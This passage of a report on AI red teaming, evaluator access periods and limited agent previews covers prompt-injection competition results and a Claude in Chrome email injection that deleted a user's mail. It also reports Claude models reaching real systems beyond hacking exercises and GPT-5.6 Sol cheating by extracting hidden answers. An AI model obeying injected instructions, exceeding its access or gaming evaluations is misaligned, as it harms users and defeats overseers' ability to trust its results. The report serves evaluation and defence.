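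The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a forbidden outcome and criteria for success. In one example, an attacker got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They could attack directly, by addressing the agent as a user would, or indirectly, by planting a prompt injection in material it would read. New scenarios and agent capabilities appeared every week. AI systems judged the attacks first, and participants could appeal to human experts at UK AISI.

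Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. The organisers report higher attack success rates because they divide successes by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts.

| What the attacker got the agent to do | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
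| Adopt goals that conflicted with its rules | 7.0% | not tested | 7.0% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

The row on prohibited actions matters most for high-privilege systems. Indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. The agents were fairly good at refusing forbidden requests from users but much worse at ignoring instructions that a stranger had put in a document. A developer that red-teams only through the chat window would therefore miss most of the danger.

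Participants repeatedly produced each of the forbidden outcomes with every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on others, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One simple attack caused rule violations in 58% of the scenarios tested on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and participants needed to change only the harmful task.

More capable models were not reliably safer. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks. Giving models more time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. A developer that replaces an agent's model therefore can't assume the new one will be at least as secure.

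All these models are now old and the tools were simulated, so the percentages do not describe current products. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is more informative because it shows how much a result can depend on the threat model.

### What a failed attack shows

Red teaming can show that a system has failures, but it can't show that none remain. Computer scientists have long said the same of testing ordinary software, and it applies more strongly to an agent that reads emails and web pages, because nobody can list everything it might encounter. A report of no failures may mean that the system is secure, or that the testers were unskilled, rushed or looking in the wrong place.

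Defenders of red teaming reply that the effort needed to break a system is a measure of its security. If an amateur can find a weakness in one product in five minutes, but a team of experts needs two months to find one in another, the second product is safer, even though neither is secure. Testers can report this effort as the number of attempts, hours or dollars spent before the first success.

In a similar test, the competition's organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With a single attempt, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attempts, most models came close to 100%, and after 100 nearly all the models had failed in nearly all the scenarios. The models differed after one attempt but hardly at all after 100, so a developer that reported only the single-attempt figure would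 make its model look more resistant to repeated attacks than it is.

Failed attempts also put an upper limit on the likely success rate of similar attempts. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the red team can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. But real attackers choose their methods and will try other kinds of attack, which this limit doesn't cover.

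Effort is a useful measurement if the report also states who the testers were, what access they had and what they were trying to achieve. Even then, it mainly reflects the effort needed for the first successful attack. Once someone publishes a working method, the next attacker may need only minutes. In the competition, for example, OpenAI's o3 was added late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate, presumably because participants already had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that worked.

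The effort a red team needs to break a system is useful only for comparisons. A developer can reasonably use it to judge whether a new version is harder to break than the last, or whether one more privilege makes an attack much easier. But a month without a successful attack doesn't guarantee that the next month will be the same.

### When the tests cause harm

Giving testers more access makes their results more informative, but also makes accidents more serious. In 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the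 model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI published its own report in August and no longer enables internet access as standard.

A different outside partner built the evaluations behind four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some records, which staff discovered in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Those records contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

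Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

An independent team therefore needs the same containment and monitoring as the developer's own testers. Both cases also show the value of records. The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months and was discovered only because Anthropic was preparing evidence for an outsider.

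### Who pays and who may publish

A red team with independent staff may still depend on developers for funding or permission to publish. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the 2025 competition, and their models were among those tested. The published results reflected badly on every developer, which suggests that the sponsors did not suppress unfavorable findings. Private engagements are harder to judge because the public may never learn that they took place.

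Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic has also promised to propose, by December 15, 2026, how governments could support and fund evaluators who work inside AI companies. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the developer, but the developer would still control their access unless the law required it to cooperate.

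METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR received five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, got answers to more than two dozen questions, and drew on its own measurements of the model.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR had agreed to this review before Anthropic offered deeper access. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but it did neither. Its feedback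 led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limited capabilities stop offering protection as models improve, so METR's agreement is less reassuring than it sounds.

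On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, though examiners have legal powers and METR's access is Anthropic's choice.

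The first results came on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, with the stated aim of keeping confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and how far its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

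With deeper access, METR knew much more in November than in the October review, but its readers could check less of its reasoning. Anthropic would probably have shared less if everything had to be published. Letting evaluators describe what is missing is a sensible compromise, and it would be stronger if someone other than the developer settled disputes about redactions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

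Independent testers also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

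The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

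The public evidence is not enough to tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, even one to an evaluator it hired, but it can also use confidentiality rules to get rid of critics. The effect on other employees may be similar either way. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors work there. Staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, even if the evaluator's contract promises full access. Written rules on what employees may share, agreed before an engagement begins, would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who answer the testers' questions.

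## How long red teams get before release

Outside evaluators now usually have one to three weeks with a new model before its launch, whereas GPT-4's testers had months in 2022 and 2023. A skilled team can find obvious flaws in a week but can't investigate difficult ones. The developer also has almost no time to fix a flaw and have the testers check the fix.

### Documented access periods

Developers have no common format for reporting how long testers had a model, and for many releases they have published no dates. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates that appear in system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked the results, so it may contain errors. Most of the rows below depend on it. The details for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR's reports.

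The time between first access and launch is often longer than the time testers spend working, so the table lists them separately. A dash marks a figure these sources do not give. Some engagements measured a model's capabilities and involved little attacking, but they needed time for much the same reasons.

| Model and launch | Evaluator | First access to launch | Testing time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
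| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Up to six months, by testers' accounts | — | Early snapshots |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About ten weeks | — | Several snapshots |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | — |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | — | At most 7 days | Earlier snapshot |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | — | Mostly one week | — |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | — | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | Early snapshots and final candidates |
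| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Under a week | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days | 10 days to a draft report | Early, then final |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | — | One week, with 2–3 days of red teaming | — |
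| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | — | 3 working days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | — | One week | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Less than 12 days | Two snapshots |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | — | 8 days | Two pre-release snapshots |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | — | — | Final snapshot, and a version without safeguards |
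| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | None | None |

GPT-5 had the longest documented pre-release access period of any model launched in 2025 or 2026. METR received it on July 10, 2025, 20 working days before OpenAI released it on August 7. METR shared preliminary results on August 1, its 17th working day with the model.

The table covers only releases with published dates, and other evaluators may have had more or less time, so it is weak evidence of an industry-wide trend. Still, the drop from months to days after GPT-4o is large.

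UK AISI's access to Anthropic's models has varied too. The institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the institute also ran hacking tests on Claude Opus 5. But Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government. Anthropic could refuse because the arrangement is voluntary.

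### Early and final snapshots

A long access period can include very little time with the version that people will use. METR's dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how this happens.

METR received an early snapshot on November 4, 2025, and a second on November 7. It learned only on November 11 that the second snapshot was the final one. The next day, it was warned that a bug might have affected that snapshot and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14 and published the final report on November 19. The final report's results date from after the warning, except where it refers to the early snapshot. METR described this as a two-week evaluation, but it had two days between the warning and the preliminary report.

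Red teamers worked on snapshots of GPT-4o for about ten weeks before launch. But Windows Central relays a 2024 report that OpenAI left its safety team little time to test the model and sent invitations to the launch party before the tests had run. Both accounts can be true if the ten weeks were spent on early snapshots and the rush came at the end.

METR had access only to an earlier snapshot of GPT-4.5. Outside assessors had better access to o3. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that they received both early snapshots and the final launch candidates.

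Longer testing periods can make this problem worse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) warns that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Testers can use an early snapshot to build their tests and learn how the model behaves, but they then need enough time with the final snapshot to repeat the important attacks.

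### What evaluators could not do

Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a short period preventing an evaluation. Apollo Research received one snapshot of the model on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second on Monday, January 26. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop its experiments and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on February 5 without one, so Apollo's approval can't have been a condition for release.

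Tests for deception, Apollo's speciality, are especially hard to do quickly. If a model recognises the standard scenarios, testers have to write new ones and check that those are more convincing.

Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. They can run public benchmarks and try known attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build the software a particular test needs or repeat failed runs. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability, or overstate one because they had no time to check a surprising result.

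Having only a week would rule out much of the most useful red-team work on a high-privilege agent. A team could run a collection of known prompt injections against an email assistant in that time, but it probably couldn't find two flaws in the product and combine them with a hijacking method, as CAISI did with ChatGPT agent.

The best-known evidence for longer testing is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Its main finding was that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models described the change, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety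 systems, replied that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

The sources were anonymous, and the accounts do not identify the capabilities that took two months to find. GPT-4 was also unfamiliar, and a team with today's methods might find the same capabilities sooner. The sources described less than a week for testing o3, which seems to conflict with the three weeks in the table, a figure reported by METR. Different testers may have had different access. Even so, no documented testing period since GPT-4o has lasted two months, so testers would probably have missed any flaw that took that long to find.

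More time would not solve every problem. METR (2026) had the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, and the model's unedited reasoning, but could not robustly measure its time horizon. (A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.) The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer.

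METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. A longer evaluation could have included more tasks that were hard to cheat on. But METR also worried that future models might learn to evade monitoring. It concluded that no traditional pre-release evaluation could rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

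METR's four-week evaluation of GPT-5 also benefited from more information. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer in *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits an AI review of the model's reasoning, which detected many cases of cheating, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions.

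### The parts of a red-team period

A complete red-team period includes setup, first attacks, deep work on long or complicated tasks, a report, a fix and a retest. The published dates are enough to estimate roughly how long each part takes.

| Part | Working days | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 1–5 | METR could read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning on day 2 and had OpenAI's most important answers on day 5 |
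| First attacks | 2–5 | CAISI spent at least 2–3 days red teaming Opus 4.5; UK AISI had 3 days with Opus 4.6 |
| Deep work | 7–14 | What remains of METR's 17 days on GPT-5 after setup and first tests |
| Report | 2–4 | METR drafted one report within 2 days of the bug warning; its GPT-5 report came out 4 days after the preliminary results |
| Fix | 1–10 | Mostly a guess, since METR's reports and the compilation do not date any fixes |
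| Retest | 2–5 | METR repeated its tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within 5 days of the bug warning |

The setup estimate assumes a team that already has its tools and a working relationship with the developer. The estimate will probably grow. After the accidents during outside hacking tests in 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. Reviews can also take longer than planned. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes one that took six days instead of two.

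How long a fix takes depends on the flaw. A developer might remove a permission or add an approval step in a day. Retraining takes much longer, and Anthropic needed several rounds in the six weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. Ten days allows for one quick round of retraining at most.

Retesting can be fast when it is mostly automated. METR could rerun the 170 tasks in its suite for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without redesigning them. People who found a flaw by hand need longer because they have to look for new ways around the fix.

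The whole sequence takes 15 to 43 working days, or roughly three to nine weeks. Testing and reporting take 12 to 28 of those days, and one fix and its retest take the other 3 to 15. Some of the work can overlap, because engineers can repair the first flaw while testers look for the next. But even if a team with five working days skipped the deep work, it would need at least three days for setup and first attacks and two for a report, so the developer would receive the findings on the last day.

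### The 20-day standards

The most prominent minimum is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Developers who sign the code must give evaluation teams enough time to suit the risk and the evaluation method, including how new the method is. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of enough time in most cases, so the figure is weaker than a fixed requirement.

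Charnock and colleagues describe this at one point as a requirement, but the wording allows a shorter period if a developer can justify it. The time covers designing or adapting tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Fixing a flaw and testing the fix would take additional time. The appendix with the example doesn't specify how many of the days evaluators should spend with the final snapshot.

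The same standard of adequate time applies to a developer's own evaluators and to outside ones, but two exemptions let developers go without outside evaluators. The first covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the full process. To qualify, a new model must raise no materially different risk scenario and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also have no known change, for instance in its tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. The second exemption covers developers that searched early and still found no qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

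The code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The risk that a stranger tricks an email assistant into forwarding a bank statement doesn't clearly fall under any of them, so the 20 days may not apply to the prompt injection tests that matter most to the assistant's users.

Signing the Code of Practice is optional. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

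AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It also gives a figure of 20 business days, but with different qualifications. In the passage miclchen quotes, at least that long is "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation of "substantially novel systems". A developer could reasonably give less time for a minor update, but a shorter period would be harder to justify for an agent that is newly able to make payments, even if the underlying model is old.

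Based on the breakdown above, 20 days seems a sensible figure for testing and reporting, since it is midway between 12 and 28. None of the documented periods after GPT-5 was that long. This doesn't prove that anyone violated the code, because the figure is only an example and the developers' own teams may have had more time.

### Government access in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. It directed agencies to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, because of concerns about stifling innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) found no other substantive difference between the two versions.

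The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test of hacking ability. Agencies had until August 1 to develop the test and the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and can help choose the trusted partners.

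A developer that offers three days, or none, does not violate the order, which expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. Developers may still face pressure to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether officials might use the review to extract concessions.

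Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so a developer that used the whole period would give the government roughly the time suggested in the European code. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the public may get it later. But the review is about hacking, so it might not reveal that an assistant deletes the wrong files or obeys instructions in a stranger's email.

Congress is considering stricter rules, including Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes the act as one of three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

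Under the voluntary arrangements, a developer can launch before testers have finished, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. If the law required approval, an unfinished evaluation could hold up the launch. The approving agency would need enough skilled staff to avoid long delays, and enough independence to refuse approval even when a company has already announced a launch date.

### The case for short periods

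Developers have some good arguments against a fixed minimum time for red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, favours matching the timing and depth of outside assessments to the model, its use and the risk.

One argument for shorter tests is that a developer that waits a month may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. TechBriefly attributes OpenAI's shorter tests to this pressure. But OpenAI gave METR seven days with GPT-4.5 and four weeks with GPT-5 in the same year, so it evidently had some choice despite the competition. Four weeks of access also need not delay release by four weeks, because outsiders can start on an early snapshot while the developer finishes the model.

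Frequent updates make long red-team periods harder to arrange. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5. A red-team period of 20 business days (28 calendar days) would have taken up more than a third of that time. If every minor version needed the full period, evaluators would have little time for other work.

Reusing earlier work can shorten the task. METR had already studied GPT-5, so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it asked the narrower question of whether the new model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. Two weeks were enough for METR to measure a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and conclude that it was. However, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, and it did not cover misuse or most forms of sabotage.

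Reusing old results works less well for security. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agentic contexts, including against prompt injection, until added safeguards closed the gap. Developers can also learn little from old results about a new privilege, such as permission to send email.

Automation saves time too, but people still have to interpret the results. During METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an AI monitor checked 385 test runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating. METR's staff reviewed the flagged runs and confirmed 14. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference between 11 hours and 270 hours came from a judgement about what should count as success, and more automated testing would not have settled that question.

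A developer can also shorten red teaming by using more people. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran its first one-week live bug bounty for prompt injection. A hundred attackers may find more in a week than five could in a month, particularly if they try different things. Adding people helps with the first attacks, but less with work that has to happen in order, such as designing an experiment, discovering that it doesn't work and designing a better one.

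The strongest argument for a short testing period is that each week without a capable model leaves some software vulnerabilities unfixed, but defenders can get early access without shortening the testing before general release. Davis Wright Tremaine describes how critical infrastructure companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, which developers could then fix before the flaws became public. For an assistant that reads mail and makes payments, a few more weeks of testing mostly delays a convenience for its users.

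Continuous access would ease several of these problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares it to the work of resident inspectors in US meat plants and nuclear power stations. Evaluators already inside a company, as METR's team now is at Anthropic, don't have to repeat the setup for each model and can begin before a final snapshot exists. They still need time with that snapshot, and the developer still needs time to act on their findings.

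## Alphas and previews for a limited number of users

An alpha or limited preview gives a restricted number of outsiders access to the system before general availability. They use it for ordinary tasks, such as scheduling meetings or filing expenses, rather than trying to break it as red teamers do. This exposes it to cluttered inboxes, badly built websites and half-explained requests that a test designer might not think of.

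### How a limited preview works

Many previews start with a waitlist, and the developer admits volunteers from it in batches and can also screen them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) sought testers for an agent that works inside the user's browser. It asked for people who were comfortable with an AI acting for them and had no safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setup.

Some privileges can start switched off. Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365, for instance, at first only let Claude search and read. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company added tools in July 2026 for sending email and changing calendars and files, and an organisation's administrators must consent before anyone can use them.

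Other actions require the user's confirmation. In the browser pilot, these included publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data. Confirmations offer limited protection because users stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

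The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was making the case for using the automated check by default. Still, a developer that relies on confirmations should ask for few of them. It may also help to ask about a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some who reject a plan probably just dislike the approach, but they are evidently reading the plan.

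The developer also needs records of each session that show what the user asked for, what the agent read and did, which actions the user approved, and which versions of the model and safeguards were running. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends versioned logs that let engineers reproduce a fault, with personal information removed where necessary. Removing it is hard for a browser agent, which takes screenshots of the tabs it works in. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that these screenshots capture whatever is visible, and that the company can keep a copy of one used in an automated safety check.

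Users' reports reach the developer through a feedback button, a support channel or a direct invitation to comment, and they can be hard to interpret. In early August 2025, users began telling Anthropic that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent, and eventually found three infrastructure bugs. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Previews have an advantage here, because volunteers can agree in advance to let engineers read their sessions.

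Developers usually widen access in batches or by subscription type, at very different speeds. Anthropic opened Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer, to Max subscribers on January 12, 2026. It added the cheaper Pro plan four days later and made Cowork generally available on April 9. Four days may be long enough to notice frequent crashes, but it may be too short to reveal errors in tasks the agent performs monthly.

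### Canary releases

Limited previews borrow from the canary release, a common practice in software engineering. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating the result. The part that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control.

An engineer might send 1% of traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. Monitoring software then compares the two on measures such as error rates and response times. If the new version does worse, the engineer sends its traffic back to the old one. If it does as well or better, the engineer increases its share. Both versions run at the same time, so a network fault raises errors in both groups and the engineer can tell that the update didn't cause it.

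The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, as Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis*. Other methods are needed to catch the rest. The software company New Relic describes canary design as a balance between duration, size and the number of measurements. A longer canary gives better data but delays the release. A larger one represents users better but harms more of them if the change is bad. Extra measurements can make the comparison more accurate but also produce more false alarms.

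Users volunteer for an alpha, whereas a canary's users may not know they are in one. An alpha also often has no control group, because a new agent has no earlier version to compare with. An alpha therefore suits a new product or privilege, while canaries are more useful after launch, when the developer changes the model or the standing instructions.

Agents also need different measurements from web servers. A failing web server usually produces an error message, but an agent that forwards a bank statement to a stranger may finish normally and report success, so error rates would not show the failure. A developer could instead count messages to new recipients, actions that users undo, and attempted actions that a safeguard blocked.

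### The Claude in Chrome pilot

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that can read pages, click links and fill in forms using the user's existing logins, so its privileges depend on what the user is logged in to. After its employees had used early versions for calendars, email drafts and expense reports, Anthropic opened a pilot to 1,000 Max subscribers on August 26, 2025. Anthropic blocked the extension from financial sites, among others, and advised users not to use it on sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information.

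Before the pilot, Anthropic tested the extension against prompt injection with 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer contained instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and a claim that no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking.

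New safeguards stopped that attack and reduced the overall success rate to 11.2%. They included better standing instructions and early versions of classifiers, programs that look for suspicious content or requests. Anthropic ran these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude asks for approval much less often, so the 11.2% rate understates the protection for users who checked each step. A separate test used four types of browser-specific attack, such as instructions placed in invisible form fields. The new safeguards reduced the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero, though Anthropic had designed some of the safeguards with them in mind.

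When Anthropic began the pilot, about one in nine deliberate attacks on the extension succeeded. That was defensible for 1,000 informed volunteers whose banks the extension could not access, partly because criminals had little reason to write attacks for such a small group. But this also meant Anthropic could not expect the pilot to reveal much about how criminals would behave once millions of people had the extension.

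Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) records how access widened during the first four months. The later rows come from the company's 2026 announcements.

| Date | Who could use it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Reading, clicking and navigating |
| September 16, 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Longer tasks that continue when the user switches tabs |
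| September 29, 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs; better handling of Gmail, Slack and other common sites |
| October 15, 2025 | No new group | Image uploads |
| November 24, 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks; carrying out a whole plan after one approval |
| December 18, 2025 | All paid plans | Recorded workflows; control from Claude's desktop app; site restrictions for administrators |
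| August 2026 | Max and Team plans first, then Pro | Browser sessions shared with Cowork |
| About a year after the pilot began | All paid plans, now as general availability | Automatic approval of actions that pass a safety check |

Each time Anthropic admitted a new group of users in 2025, it added capabilities the same day. On September 16, for instance, it increased the number of users tenfold and let the agent work longer unattended. This would have made any new problem harder to trace.

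Anthropic had also written in August that it wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. It gave no new rates when it announced the two September expansions of access. It published the next figures in November, when it opened access to all Max subscribers.

### Where the improvements came from

For the November test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work, making 100 attempts in each test environment. The company tested four models without safeguards, with the original safeguards, and with the improved ones.

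| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

This makes it possible to separate the effect of a better model from that of better safeguards. With Sonnet 4 and the original safeguards, 10.7% of attacks succeeded. Changing only the model, to Opus 4.5, would have reduced that to 7.6%, while changing only the safeguards would have reduced it to 2.0%. Sonnet 4.5, which became the extension's default model at the end of September, was no more resistant than Sonnet 4.

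How much the pilot contributed to the safeguards is less clear. Anthropic had planned to use examples from it to improve the classifiers and the models. In November, it attributed the progress to training on simulated web pages, better classifiers and human red teaming, but didn't say how much pilot users contributed to any of them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* lists three sources for the attacks the company trains against: its own automated attackers, outside red teamers and real-world monitoring. Only the monitoring could include attacks on pilot users, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

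The pilot's influence on the product is clearer. The link to Claude Code, added in December, was the feature users had requested most.

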